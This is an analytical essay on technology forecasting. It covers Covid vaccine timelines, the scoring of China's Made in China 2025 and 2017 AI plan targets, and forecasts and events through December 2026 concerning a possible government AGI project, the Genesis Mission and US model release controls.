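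Counting vaccine development from January 2020 therefore leaves out years of work, just as counting the genome project from 1990 leaves out its preparation. Operation Warp Speed deserves only part of the credit for the first authorisation, which went to Pfizer. The company took no American government money for development, although it had a federal order worth almost $2 billion for 100 million doses. Moderna's vaccine, which the government had helped to design, test and manufacture, is better evidence of what the programme achieved.

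### What a forecaster could have known in May 2020

Earlier vaccines gave forecasters no basis for predicting a Covid vaccine in less than a year. But a forecaster in May 2020 could have asked why vaccines usually took ten years, and whether each reason still applied. Companies had often spent years raising money, recruiting volunteers and waiting between stages. By then, governments were offering billions, regulators were giving Covid vaccines priority, and volunteers were plentiful.

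The chance of success was also higher than the 6% average suggested. That average counts vaccines from the laboratory stage, but about eight Covid candidates were already in human trials by mid-May. Wong, Siah and Lo (2019), in *Estimation of Clinical Trial Success Rates and Related Parameters*, found that about a third of vaccines entering human trials were eventually approved. With six independent candidates, the chance that at least one succeeds is 31% if each has a 6% chance (1 − 0.94⁶) and 91% if each has a 33% chance (1 − 0.67⁶). The 91% figure is too high for the Covid candidates because most targeted the same protein, so they were not fully independent.

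There was some biological evidence too. Most people recovered from Covid, so the immune system could usually defeat the virus, which it almost never does with HIV. In early May Chinese researchers reported that a vaccine had protected monkeys. On 18 May Moderna announced that the first eight volunteers it had tested had produced antibodies that blocked the virus.

Moderna also said that day that it expected to start its large trial in July. Allowing four to six months for recruitment, two doses and enough infections, a forecaster could have expected results between November and January. That was a best case, so the forecaster also had to allow for failure or delay. If they gave a 70% chance that one of the leading candidates would work, and a 40% chance that a working one would be authorised by the end of December, the combined chance would be 28%. That is far higher than the history of vaccines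 implied, but still well below 50%.

More confidence than that would have been hard to justify in May. Nobody knew whether antibodies would prevent illness, whether a rare side effect would stop a trial, or how many volunteers would catch the virus. No regulator had licensed an mRNA vaccine for people. Merck, one of the world's most experienced vaccine makers, announced two Covid candidates that month and abandoned both the following January because they produced weak immune responses.

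## China's dated technology plans

The Chinese government has attached dates and numbers to hundreds of technology goals, which gives forecasters a large record to check. Its five-year plans set goals for the whole economy. The plan for 2021–25 had 20 main indicators, eight classed as binding and the rest as expectations. The State Council, China's cabinet, also issues longer plans for particular technologies, and ministries, advisory bodies and local governments turn these into detailed roadmaps. The most precise numbers tend to be in the roadmaps, which the government can later say were never official.

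Made in China 2025, a ten-year plan that the State Council issued in May 2015, followed this pattern. It aimed to modernise ten manufacturing sectors, including chips, aircraft, ships and farm machinery. Most of its numbers come from a separate roadmap that an advisory committee published that October. The roadmap contained more than 250 targets, according to *Made in China 2025* (Blaugher, Gordon and Dagher-Margosian, 2025), a staff paper for a commission that advises the US Congress on China. The government called the targets non-binding, but a vice premier endorsed them and large banks cited the roadmap as guidance for their lending, so it is fair to treat them as a sponsor's schedule, though not as a formal promise.

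The baseline also changed because the committee published new versions of the roadmap in 2017, 2019 and 2023. After the United States imposed tariffs in 2018 on goods from the industries the plan targeted, Chinese officials stopped using the plan's name but continued the policy. Blaugher and colleagues therefore scored China against the 2015 version.

### Goals that are hard to score

Some goals are easy to check. The roadmap called for landing equipment on Mars by 2021, and China landed a rover there that year. Other goals, such as having more than five "internationally renowned" shipbuilders, have no clear test. The goals for new materials range from petrochemicals to graphene, so China's share of the market is hard to calculate.

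The roadmap uses "self-sufficiency" in several senses, according to *Was Made in China 2025 Successful?* (Boullenois, Black and Rosen, 2025), a study for the US Chamber of Commerce. It can mean the share of a market supplied from factories in China, whoever owns them, or only the share supplied by Chinese companies. Some targets also apply to the parts inside a product. In 2022, for example, imports met about 40% of Chinese demand for hospital CT scanners, but foreign companies, many with factories in China, held about 80% of the market. China was therefore about 60% self-sufficient by factory location and 20% by ownership.

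### From 86% to about a third

The most favourable evaluation came from the South China Morning Post, a Hong Kong newspaper owned by the Chinese technology company Alibaba. In April 2024 the newspaper compiled more than 260 goals from official books and other sources and reported that China had met over 86% of them. New materials had the lowest score, 75%.

Blaugher and colleagues concluded in November 2025 that China had broadly met its goals in about half the sectors. But of the 40 individual goals in their tables, they marked only 14 (35%) as met, with 19 missed, five mixed and two unclear. Seven of the missed goals were in aviation.

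The gap between 86% and 35% comes largely from the choice of goals. Many of the newspaper's goals were narrow technical ones, while Blaugher and colleagues concentrated on market shares and a few prominent products. In their own tables, China met seven of the 12 goals for developing a technology, but only two of the 16 for the share of its own market supplied domestically. A laboratory or a state company can build a new machine by itself, but market share also depends on customers and foreign competitors.

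Boullenois and colleagues found a similar difference. They rated four of the seven targets they could score for production in China as fully achieved, but only two of the 12 they could score for Chinese companies' market share, and wrote that China had fallen short in most areas. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *China's Next Generation Industrial Policy* nevertheless cites their study as confirming that results matched the original ambitions "to a striking degree".

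The evaluators sometimes disagree about the same target. The roadmap's target was for 95% of farm machinery to be made in China by 2025. Both studies put the domestic share at around 90% in 2023, but Boullenois and colleagues rated the target as fully achieved and Blaugher and colleagues rated it as mixed. Boullenois and colleagues also had data showing that imports were only 3% of the market for selected machines.

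Other assessments fall between these or use a different standard. Marina Zhang, a researcher at the University of Technology Sydney, estimates in CKGSB's *Made in China 2025* that China met 60–70% of the original targets. The European Union Chamber of Commerce in China assessed technological leadership in its *Made in China 2025* (2025) and found that China had clearly achieved it in three of the ten sectors, including ships and electric cars. Mischer (2025), in *Made in China 2025*, a commentary for the German research institute MERICS, objects to judging the plan by such successes and failures, because the government's priorities shifted after 2015 towards secure supply chains. A forecast has to be scored on what it originally predicted, even though it is reasonable to take such shifts into account when judging a policy.

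Several evaluators also have a stake in how China's plans are judged. The two chambers represent companies that compete with Chinese firms, and the commission advises Congress on threats from China. Their scores are still lower than the newspaper's, so a wish to exaggerate Chinese success can't explain the difference.

### Electric cars and trains, chips and aircraft

The table shows some of the main targets for these industries and their suppliers. The results come mostly from Blaugher and colleagues.

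| Field | Target | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Electric cars | Sell 3 million a year by 2025 | 3.5 million in 2021 |
| Electric cars | Chinese brands have 80% of the home market by 2025 | About 91% in 2024 |
| Batteries | Chinese control of the whole electric-car supply chain | Largely achieved, including finished batteries |
| High-speed rail | Trains that run at 350 km/h | 17 lines at that speed |
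| Rail equipment | 40% of sales abroad by 2025 | 16% in 2020–23 |
| Chips | Supply 50% of domestic demand by 2020 | 16.6% in 2020 |
| Chipmaking equipment | Supply 50% of domestic demand by 2020 | 16% in late 2024 |
| Aircraft | Deliver a 150-seat jet by 2020 | In airline service from 2023 |
| Aircraft | Deliver a 280-seat jet by 2025 | Still in design in 2025 |
| Jet engines | Bring the CJ-1000A engine to market by 2025 | Still in trials in 2025 |

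China reached the sales target for electric cars four years early, a slippage ratio of about 0.6. The government had promoted the industry since 2007. It subsidised manufacturers and buyers, and from 2015 to 2019 only cars with Chinese-made batteries qualified for the subsidies. Local governments bought electric buses and taxis. The carmaker BYD sold about 69,000 electric and hybrid vehicles in 2015 and 4.3 million in 2024. The result for market share is less certain, because Boullenois and colleagues also rate that target as achieved but quote an estimate of only 52% for 2023.

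The high-speed rail target was much easier. Trains were already running at 350 km/h between Beijing and Tianjin in 2008, and Chinese manufacturers held about 85% of the domestic market by 2009. They had learned from foreign companies, which had to share their technology to win Chinese contracts. Selling trains abroad was harder, and China's exports of rail products fell from $5.4 billion in 2015 to $3.8 billion in 2023. Chinese manufacturers were busy supplying the home network, which more than doubled in length over the same years.

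The best-known target for chips is 70% self-sufficiency by 2025, but the State Council's plan set that figure for core components and basic materials in general, not for chips alone. The roadmap had separate figures for chips, including the 50% for 2020, which it presented as a projection. Most of its deadlines for the industry were in 2030. Even so, Blaugher and colleagues expected Chinese manufacturers to supply only about 30% of the country's chips by the end of 2025, less than half the 70% figure.

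If the share rose from 16.6% in 2020 to 30% in 2025 and continues at that pace, it will reach 50% around 2033. The slippage ratio for the 2020 figure would then be about 3.4. This is a rough estimate because the two percentages come from different sources and may not count the same things. Progress has been uneven. China's share of world capacity for older kinds of logic chips rose from 19% in 2015 to 33% in 2023, but its most advanced chips remained at least two years behind the world's best.

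State-led investment in chips exceeded $150 billion by 2024, so money was not the obvious constraint. American export controls also don't explain the missed 2020 deadline. The United States had restricted some Chinese companies earlier, but it didn't impose country-wide controls on advanced chips and equipment until October 2022, almost two years after the deadline.

The 150-seat jet is the C919, built by the state-owned company COMAC. Its slippage ratio is about 1.5 against the roadmap and 1.8 against COMAC's 2015 promise of a first delivery in 2019. State-owned airlines have ordered the jet in large numbers, but it depends on foreign suppliers for its engines and many other systems. In 2020 almost three fifths of its main suppliers were American. COMAC delivered 13 of the jets in 2024, which met about 7% of Chinese demand for large airliners, compared with a target of 10% for 2025.

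### The national AI plan of 2017

In July 2017 the State Council issued the New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan, with milestones for 2020, 2025 and 2030. Its numerical targets are for the size of the AI industry. Its technology goals are mostly set relative to other countries, and the plan gives no way to measure them.

| Year | Goal | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Core AI industry worth more than 150 billion yuan | Probably met |
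| 2020 | Technology level with the world's most advanced | Too vague |
| 2020 | First ethical norms and rules in some areas | Met |
| 2025 | Core AI industry worth more than 400 billion yuan | Met by 2022 |
| 2025 | Some technologies and applications lead the world | Met on a generous reading |
| 2025 | Major breakthroughs in basic theory | Too vague |
| 2025 | First system of AI laws and regulations | Mostly met |
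| 2030 | China is the world's main centre of AI innovation | Not yet due |
| 2030 | Core AI industry worth more than 1 trillion yuan | Not yet due |

How China's core AI industry compares with the plan's targets depends on which companies are counted. For 2020, the consultancy iResearch estimated the industry at about 150 billion yuan, almost exactly the target, while a research institute under the industry ministry estimated about 300 billion. The institute's estimate for 2022 was about 508 billion yuan, already above the 400 billion target for 2025. The plan also set targets for "related industries", rising to 5 trillion yuan in 2025. Those targets can't be scored usefully, because almost any business that uses AI could count as related.

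Whether China met its goal of matching the world's best technology by 2020 depends on the field. Chinese companies were among the leaders in face recognition that year, but had nothing equivalent to OpenAI's language model GPT-3. The goal for 2025 was easier to meet because the plan required only "some" technologies to lead. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that anyone could download and that performed about as well as OpenAI's best released reasoning model on several mathematics and programming tests. That put China ahead in freely available models, though not in AI as a whole.

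The regulatory goals are easier to check. A government committee published principles for AI in 2019. By the end of 2023 China had binding rules on recommendation algorithms, deepfakes and generative AI, though it still had no general AI law. Governments can meet goals like these by themselves because they write the rules.

Ministries again gave more precise numbers than the State Council. In December 2017 the industry ministry issued a three-year plan that aimed for 96% average accuracy in recognising spoken Chinese by 2020. Even this target is hard to score, because a system can pass with clear recordings and fail with noisy ones. Japan's 1981 plan had the same weakness in its target of 90% accurate translation.

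### Computing power at Horinger

The 2017 plan set no headline target for computing power, which has since become one of the main limits on developing AI. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, estimated the capacity of Huawei's data centre in Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest AI data centres. They counted the cooling units visible in satellite images and calculated how much computing equipment those units could cool. They then used estimates of Huawei's chip sales to work out which chips the buildings probably contained.

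To compare different chips, they converted the total into equivalents of the H100, a widely used chip from the American company Nvidia. Huawei's 910C chip counts as about 0.76 of an H100. Horinger had the equivalent of about 81,000 H100s in operation, with a 90% range of 36,000 to 141,000. That is about 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2, SpaceX's data centre in Tennessee and the largest AI data centre in the world. At the top of the range, the share would be about an eighth.

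Slow construction does not seem to be the main reason. According to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026), builders began clearing the land in October 2023 and the first building was running by June 2025. China also has abundant electricity. Cottier and Bye attribute Huawei's lag behind Nvidia to American export controls. Epoch AI expects Horinger to grow to the equivalent of 141,000 H100s by early 2028, an eighth of what Colossus 2 already has.

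This is only one site, and Cottier and Bye think two other Chinese data centres may match or slightly exceed it. But production figures show a similar gap. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) puts Huawei's total output of computing power at roughly a twenty-fifth of Nvidia's. A longer Epoch AI analysis finds that Huawei is short of the fast memory that AI chips need. It projects that Nvidia's advantage in memory supply will shrink from 73-fold in 2026 to 11-fold in 2028, but that Nvidia's lead in computing power per unit of memory will grow.

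This makes the 2030 goal look unlikely if being the main centre of AI innovation means having the most computing power. But the plan doesn't specify a measure, and China could still claim success by the number of AI papers, since its researchers already publish more than those of any other country.

### Political continuity and foreign technology

One explanation for China's successes is that a one-party state meets its target dates more reliably. The Communist Party does not have to hand a programme to a rival party after an election, as happened to the American Moon programmes of 1989 and 2004. China has supported shipbuilding since about 2000 and electric cars since 2007. Its space programme, which the state largely runs, met four of the five goals that Blaugher and colleagues list, and finished its space station two years late. Its 2030 date for a crewed Moon landing is still ahead.

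But the same government supported chips and airliners for just as long and missed those targets by years. Sustained support kept the programmes going but didn't solve their technical problems. Chinese officials also change their minds. Subsidies for computer-controlled machine tools ended when local governments turned to robots, and some manufacturers went bankrupt. The government also lost interest in fuel-efficient petrol cars once electric cars took off. In the late 1970s it adopted a ten-year plan for heavy industry, then abandoned the plan halfway through.

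A better explanation for the pattern is that China met targets where its companies were already close and missed them where foreign companies controlled essential technology. In 2015, Chinese shipyards already delivered 36% of the world's ships by tonnage, and Chinese manufacturers held more than 95% of the domestic wind turbine market. By contrast, the Dutch company ASML is the only supplier of the most advanced chip-printing machines, and only a few companies make commercial jet engines.

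Electric cars don't quite fit, because in 2015 Chinese companies were far behind in conventional cars and still small in electric ones. But no foreign company had decades of experience mass-producing electric cars. The important question may be whether a competitor has a lead that is hard to copy, rather than whether China already has one. Drones support this view. The Chinese company DJI dominates the world market, although the roadmap set only vague goals for drones.

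This evidence cannot show how much one-party rule helped. Many of the roadmap's targets were based on existing trends, so in strong industries they partly predicted what would have happened anyway, and no democracy set the same 250 targets for comparison. China's continuity probably does lower the risk of cancellation, which matters most for programmes lasting ten years or more.

For AI, a forecaster should give more weight to China's access to advanced chips than to its reputation for keeping to plans. Neither is much help in judging whether Beijing will centralise AI development, as some people have predicted, because that depends on what its leaders decide.

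## Forecasts of a government AGI project and what governments had done by December 2026

Since 2020, forecasters have put dates and probabilities on a government AGI project, mostly a US one. Few of their deadlines have passed. The forecasts also use different definitions of "AGI" and "project", so similar percentages may refer to quite different events.

### Aschenbrenner, the commission and *AI 2027*

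In June 2024, Aschenbrenner expected the mood in Washington to turn sombre around 2026 or 2027, and wrote that a government AGI project would be under way "by late 26/27/28". His forecast is therefore wrong only if no project has started by the end of 2028.

*Situational Awareness* relies on the precedent of the Manhattan Project, in which the American government acted once most of the relevant scientists believed a bomb was close. Aschenbrenner expects similar agreement to form about AGI, helped along by frightening demonstrations, such as an AI system that helps novices make biological weapons or hacks critical systems by itself. The history only partly supports this. Roosevelt sped up the research after reading the scientists' findings, but he approved production plants only after Pearl Harbor, so agreement among scientists might not have been enough.

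In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. It defined AGI as systems at least as good as people at every kind of mental work. The commission gave no date or probability, so its proposal can't be scored as a forecast. The commission cannot fund such a programme itself, and two years later Congress had not funded one.

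*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo and colleagues, April 2025) is a month-by-month scenario that includes several dated claims about governments. In mid-2026 China's leaders start to nationalise AI research, merging the best researchers into a group led by one company and building a central computing site beside a nuclear power plant. Late in 2026 the Pentagon quietly begins contracting directly with the leading American AI company. During 2027 the American government gains a say in that company's main decisions about training and releasing models. With this many linked details, some will be wrong even if the scenario's general direction is right, so one missed date is weaker evidence against it than against a single forecast.

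### Metaculus and Manifold

Metaculus is a website that combines predictions from volunteers. For the past two years, the median answer to its question *When (if ever) will a Manhattan/Apollo project toward AGI be launched?* (2020) has been 2027 or 2028.

| When read | Median launch date | Years ahead (approximate) |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2024 | May 2028 | 3.5 |
| July 2025 | 27 June 2027 | 2.0 |
| October 2025 | 22 November 2027 | 2.1 |
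| July 2026 | 19 February 2028 | 1.6 |

In the year to July 2026 the median moved almost eight months later. That resembles the sliding dates for ITER and Artemis, but it doesn't necessarily mean the forecasts were bad. If a launch is equally likely in every year, a year without one leaves the median wait unchanged, so the median date should move a full year later. The smaller shift means that the forecasters thought a launch had become slightly more likely, or that some of them hadn't updated.

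In July 2026, the combined prediction of 91 forecasters on Metaculus gave a 25% chance that a government AGI project would start before 10 July 2026, a date that had passed or was days away. A year earlier, the equivalent date was 5 October 2025, which also passed with the question still open. The forecasters disagreed widely. Their combined prediction in 2026 put a quarter of the probability after July 2033, and in 2025 it gave a 12% chance that no project would start before the end of 2049.

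Manifold, a play-money prediction market, has a question titled *"Manhattan Project" for AGI before 2029?* Its criteria come from Aschenbrenner's description, including a requirement that the core research team of at least 200 people move to a secure location. The market probability was 40% in December 2024, with 38 traders, and had fallen to 35% by January 2025, with 42 traders.

Traders in a second market bet on whether the United States or China will create a public AI "Manhattan Project". Any single AI project of $10 billion or more counts, as does nationalising an AI laboratory worth that much. The table compares the prices in July 2025 with those on Manifold in April 2026.

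| Deadline | July 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| By 2026 | 34% | 8% |
| By 2027 | 48% | 42% |
| By 2028 | 59% | 59% |
| By 2029 | 70% | 70% |
| By 2030 | 77% | 77% |

Only seven people had traded in this market, and the prices for the last three deadlines did not change in nine months. Assuming no earlier launch, the April prices imply a 37% chance of one between the first two deadlines (34 ÷ 92), but only 23% between the last two (7 ÷ 30). Traders probably lowered the nearest price as time ran out and left the others alone, though somebody may have had a reason to expect a burst of activity in 2027.

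### How one event could settle the questions differently

The hypothetical events below show how much the definition affects what counts as a government AGI project. The last column refers to a workshop question that counts a project only if the government decides when training starts and stops, acquires the finished model, and is the first to get a system that speeds up AI research tenfold.

| Event | Aschenbrenner's forecast | 200-researcher market | $10 billion market | Workshop question |
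|---|---|---|---|---|
| Congress gives one public laboratory $12 billion for AI in science | No | No | Yes | No |
| The Pentagon pays a company $20 billion to build AGI, and the company decides how to train it | Arguably yes | No | Probably yes | No |
| The government openly takes over a large AI company and moves 300 researchers to a secure site, but a rival company gets there first | Yes | Probably yes | Yes | No |
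| The government secretly directs a company's training run and takes the model, which is the first of its kind | Yes | Only if the researchers move | No | Yes |

Someone could therefore be right to expect a project and still lose money on one of the markets. Averaging the percentages would not give the probability of any particular event.

### The IAPS workshop

The most careful estimate comes from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), an American think tank. *The US Government's Role in Advanced AI Development* (Anderson-Samways and Delaney, 2025) describes a three-hour online workshop with six professional forecasters and five experts on American AI policy. The experts had worked in places including the Pentagon, the CIA, a national laboratory and two large AI companies.

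The method was a variant of the Delphi technique that RAND used in 1964. The participants also looked at data on past technologies and discussed their disagreements before making their final estimates. They did not have to agree.

Anderson-Samways and Delaney's target was AIR-10, an AI system that makes leading research teams ten times as fast at improving AI algorithms and designs. In principle, one could test this by giving some teams ten weeks without any AI made after 2022 and others one week with the new system, then asking judges to compare the results without knowing which teams produced them. They chose this target because they found other definitions of advanced AI too vague, too easy to meet with a system that changes little, or limited to one kind of impact, such as military. AIR-10 is close to Aschenbrenner's definition of AGI but narrower than the usual one, since a system could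 qualify without matching people at most other intellectual work.

Participants estimated the chance that a government-led project builds and acquires AIR-10, assuming that someone in the United States develops it by the end of 2035. The average answer was 34%, with an average 90% interval of 11–61%. Each interval was the range in which a participant thought a perfectly informed and rational forecaster's answer would fall. The policy experts averaged 40% and the forecasters 28%.

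| Form of the project | Average probability |
|---|---|
| Government coordinates several laboratories | 14% |
| One company works under a voluntary contract | 9% |
| A government laboratory does all the work | 4% |
| Government takes over a company's project midway | 4% |
| Government legally compels a company to build it | 3% |

The 34% is the chance that AIR-10 would be government-led if it arrived in the United States by 2035. If the chance of that arrival were 60%, the chance of a government-led AIR-10 by 2035 would be 0.6 × 34%, or about 20%. These figures leave out any project that the government starts but a company beats, so the chance of a launch must be higher than the chance of getting there first. According to Anderson-Samways and Delaney, Metaculus forecasters at about the same time gave only a 13% chance that a government project would develop "transformative AI". That is compatible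 with a median launch date in 2027 or 2028 if most of those forecasters expected someone else to develop it first.

Three participants thought that competition with China would push the government towards a project. Four thought officials would prefer to support private companies, because they believe in markets or lack expertise. Four argued that AIR-10 might arrive within a few years, before the government could organise a project. One added that officials in Washington might not take much notice of tenfold faster research, and might react only to a later and more obviously dangerous system.

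The participants gave a 46% chance that, if a government-led project built the first AIR-10, the military or the intelligence agencies would control it. The Pentagon has a large budget and experience with advanced research. But the Department of Energy has more powerful computers, and military control might exclude the many foreign researchers at the leading companies.

Few participants changed their minds after discussion, and their first estimates explained about 90% of the variation in their final ones. Eleven of the 26 people invited took part, and they disagreed so much that their average is sensitive to who accepted the invitation.

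### From 23% to 78%, depending on the reference class

The participants saw data on 35 American innovations in five overlapping reference classes. For each class, Anderson-Samways and Delaney counted how many innovations came from a project that met their strict definition of government-led.

| Reference class | Led by the government |
|---|---|
| Megaprojects costing more than 0.1% of GDP | 78% |
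| Ambitious science and engineering projects | 63% |
| Technologies with both beneficial and harmful uses | 57% |
| General-purpose technologies, such as the computer | 40% |
| Historically significant AI models | 23% |

AGI could belong to all five. A statistical tool that weighted them equally gave a 59% probability of a government-led AIR-10 (90% interval: 21–88%). Eight of the eleven participants raised their estimates after seeing the data, but their average stayed far below the tool's figure. One reason for caution was that the government has led fewer such projects since the Cold War.

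A study on the EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement, estimated a base rate of 28%, near the bottom of this range. Critics disputed how it had coded its cases. Such disputes matter because the samples are small. In a class of seven innovations, recoding one moves the share by 14 percentage points. Cases in which a company does the work with public money are also hard to code, because the coder has to judge who could have stopped the work.

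These data also can't show how often governments launch projects, because all 35 cases are technologies that somebody eventually built. They leave out projects that a government considered but never started, or started and abandoned. The shares show who built the technologies, which suits the workshop's question because it assumes that someone succeeds.

### The case that no project is needed

Governments paid for the atomic bomb and the Moon landings because no private customer would have. Companies are already trying to build AGI, and customers are waiting to pay for it. The writer Benjamin Todd estimated that OpenAI and Anthropic together had reached $100 billion in annualised revenue by July 2026. A government that wants AGI might therefore only have to buy it, and three of the workshop's participants thought a government was more likely to acquire a system after a company had built one.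 The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 gave the private sector the leading role.

A project run by the government itself would also start at a disadvantage because, as four participants pointed out, government laboratories lag far behind the companies in computing power and especially in talent. A takeover could make this worse if researchers resigned in protest. The participants thought a contract or a consortium was the most likely form because either would avoid some of these problems.

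A government can also get much of the control it wants without running an AGI project itself. Deric Cheng and Corin Katzke argued in *Soft Nationalization* (2024) that the United States would probably extend its influence over AI companies step by step, through tools such as export controls, security rules and contracts. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang raised another objection in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), warning that an American Manhattan Project for AI could provoke China to race or to sabotage the project.

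Aschenbrenner answers that officials will not leave a decisive military technology to private companies, which he thinks cannot keep it safe from foreign spies. This argument is persuasive if officials come to see AI mainly as a weapon, but if they continue to see it mainly as an industry, the companies' success is a reason for the government to stay out.

### The Genesis Mission's milestones

The Genesis Mission, which President Trump launched on 24 November 2025, is the nearest thing the United States has to a national AI programme. His order, *Launching the Genesis Mission* (Federal Register, 2025), calls for an effort "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project" to speed up scientific discovery with AI. The order gave the Department of Energy (DOE) a series of deadlines for building a platform that connects government data, supercomputers and AI models.

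| Time allowed | Due date | Task | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 days | 23 January 2026 | Send the president's science adviser a list of at least 20 scientific challenges | DOE published 26 on 12 February |
| 30 days after that list | Late February if the list was on time | Adviser coordinates a longer list with other agencies | White House announced challenges for many agencies in July |
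| 90 days | 22 February | Identify available computing resources | The order required no publication |
| 120 days | 24 March | Identify the first data and models, and plan how to add more | The order required no publication |
| 240 days | 22 July | Review laboratories that robots could run | The order required no publication |
| 270 days | 21 August | Try to demonstrate the platform on at least one challenge | DOE showed a recorded demonstration on 22 July |
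| One year | 24 November | Report to the president | The order required no publication |

In January 2026 Darío Gil, the Department of Energy (DOE) official who runs the mission, was confident of reaching the order's goals, according to FedScoop's *Energy official says agency will deliver Genesis Mission goals*. The first list of challenges was published 20 days after its deadline, according to DOE's *Energy Department Announces 26 Genesis Mission Science and Technology Challenges* (2026). The slippage ratio is 1.3 if measured by publication, but the order only required DOE to send the list to the White House, which it may have done on time. On the morning of publication, Zhang (2026) still reported in *DOE Prepares Scientific Challenges for Genesis Mission* that the list would come soon.

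The 270-day milestone is the most important because it concerns a working system. DOE gave its demonstration on day 240, a month early, at a conference in Washington. According to FedScoop's *Energy Department demos Genesis Mission platform* (2026), the demonstration came after several delays and false starts, and some of the audience were disappointed to see a video. The video showed researchers choosing an AI model, getting access to it without a purchasing process, and connecting it to laboratory data and simulation programs. DOE said 278 research teams would get access.

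Whether the demonstration met the milestone depends on how strictly one reads the milestone. The order required DOE to "seek to demonstrate" an initial operating capability, if it had the money, so even a failed attempt might have complied. On that reading, DOE succeeded a month early. A stricter reading would require outside researchers to be using the platform on one of the 26 challenges, which a recording can't establish. After the demonstration, the director of one national laboratory said his staff were excited to use the platform "as it emerges".

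The final goal is to double the productivity and impact of American science and engineering within a decade, or by about 2035. Like several goals in China's 2017 AI plan, it has no agreed measure.

The mission is not a government AGI project in either the strict or the looser sense, because DOE is not trying to build AGI and its platform gives scientists access to models that companies have trained and still control. The department has moved a little closer to training general models itself. In August 2026 it asked researchers and companies for advice on building AI models that anyone could download (Bennet, 2026, *DOE Seeks Input for Genesis Mission Initiative to Build Open-Weight AI Models*). The request was about a scientific tool and included no deadline for AGI.

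### Money for the mission

DOE paid for the first year with a series of fairly small awards. In December 2025 it announced $320 million, mostly for its own laboratories (Zhang, *Genesis Mission Starting to Take Shape*, 2025). In March 2026 it offered research teams another $293 million (Department of Energy, *Energy Department Announces $293 Million in Funding to Support Genesis Mission*, 2026), and by July it had allocated $250 million of that.

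Awards for larger teams were due by mid-September. DOE announced $159 million of them about three weeks late, on 8 October (Graham, 2026, *Energy debuts new Genesis Mission, quantum computing initiatives*).

The headline figures are much bigger. In July the White House's *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* (2026) described commitments from more than 15 agencies. These include datasets and the use of existing facilities as well as research awards, so the total isn't comparable to a new budget of $5 billion. Companies including Nvidia, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had pledged $2.4 billion in AI tools and computing time by October, according to Wilkinson's *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits for Genesis Mission* (2026).

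The White House asked for $1.2 billion for DOE's AI and quantum office for fiscal year 2027, but both chambers of Congress rejected the request. A Senate draft would allow about $468 million for related work across three DOE offices (Wilkinson, 2026, *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding*). In early December DOE was still operating at the previous year's funding levels under a temporary law due to expire on 11 December.

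Gil told Wilkinson that the mission was "limited by funding" and could not succeed on the intended scale unless Congress adopted it as its own. In June he had also wanted a bipartisan law to make the mission last, according to Axios' *Meet the official quietly leading Trump's science and tech push* (2026). Both points fit the history of the Moon programmes, two of which ended after the White House changed parties. People in existing science programmes may also resist the mission. In an interview with Zhang (2026), *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*, Gil disputed reports that his office was diverting research money to Genesis.

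The mission could still affect the $10 billion market. Federal and company commitments add up to about $7.5 billion, and the market's criteria allow AI-related goals other than AGI. But the criteria exclude collections of small grants, which describes much of Genesis so far. If Congress gave the mission several billion dollars for one large facility, traders could reasonably disagree about whether it counted as an AI Manhattan Project, even though nobody there was working on AGI.

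### The Super Intelligence Force and control over releases

On 4 October 2026 President Trump announced a task force called the "Super Intelligence Force", though the name suggests a project to build superintelligence. The director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission lead it, according to *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026). Trump said it would consult AI companies, consumers, public interest groups, religious organisations and operators of critical infrastructure, according to *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (Fortune, 2026).

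Trump had met the heads of the largest AI companies the week before the announcement, according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* (2026). The announcement shows that the White House was paying more attention to advanced AI, roughly when Aschenbrenner had expected it to. But consulting people about AI is very different from deciding when to train it. Roosevelt's uranium committee of 1939 also began modestly, and more than three years passed before he approved full-scale plants. Most advisory committees never lead to a project of that scale.

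Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) describes how the US government has taken more direct control over which models companies can release. In June 2026 Trump ordered a voluntary framework under which companies would give the government access to their best models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaimed any licensing requirement. But on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which came back on 1 July. OpenAI then limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

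Lawfare's analysis calls the result a licensing system in practice. It gives officials something close to a veto at the end of the process, at least for some models. Companies still choose what to train and when, pay for the training and own the models. Anderson-Samways and Delaney's definition of a government-led project excludes a similar case, in which the White House could stop a company's training run but never does, and the company releases the model itself.

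This kind of control could make a project either less or more likely. Officials who can block a dangerous release have less need to take over the company. But regular access to unreleased models would give them earlier warning of AIR-10 and more expertise. A lack of both was among the workshop's main reasons to doubt that the government would act in time.

### No visible merger in China

By December 2026, there was no public sign that China had begun to merge its AI companies, a step *AI 2027* had placed in the middle of that year. DeepSeek was still developing and running its own models, and TechNode reported in December that Huawei chips were handling much of the traffic for one of them. Huawei itself runs the large data centre at Horinger.

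The government's stated priority has been to spread AI through the economy. The State Council's "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 set targets of more than 70% adoption of AI agents and AI-equipped devices by 2027 and 90% by 2030. A government can pursue both wide adoption and a central AGI project, but wide adoption doesn't require such a project and may compete with it for scarce chips.

China could be running a project in secret. American analysts missed Soviet uranium mines in the 1940s, and outsiders might miss a few hundred researchers in a closed laboratory. The project in the scenario would be harder to hide, because it involves well-known companies and almost half of China's AI computing power. The lack of public evidence is therefore a strong reason to doubt a merger on that scale, but a much weaker reason to doubt a small secret programme.

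### Which forecasts have resolved

| Forecast | Deadline | Position on 5 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027*: China begins to centralise AI research | Mid-2026 | Apparently wrong |
| *AI 2027*: the Pentagon contracts directly with a leading AI company | Late 2026 | Happened early, in 2025 |
| $10 billion market, first deadline | 2026 | No qualifying project so far |
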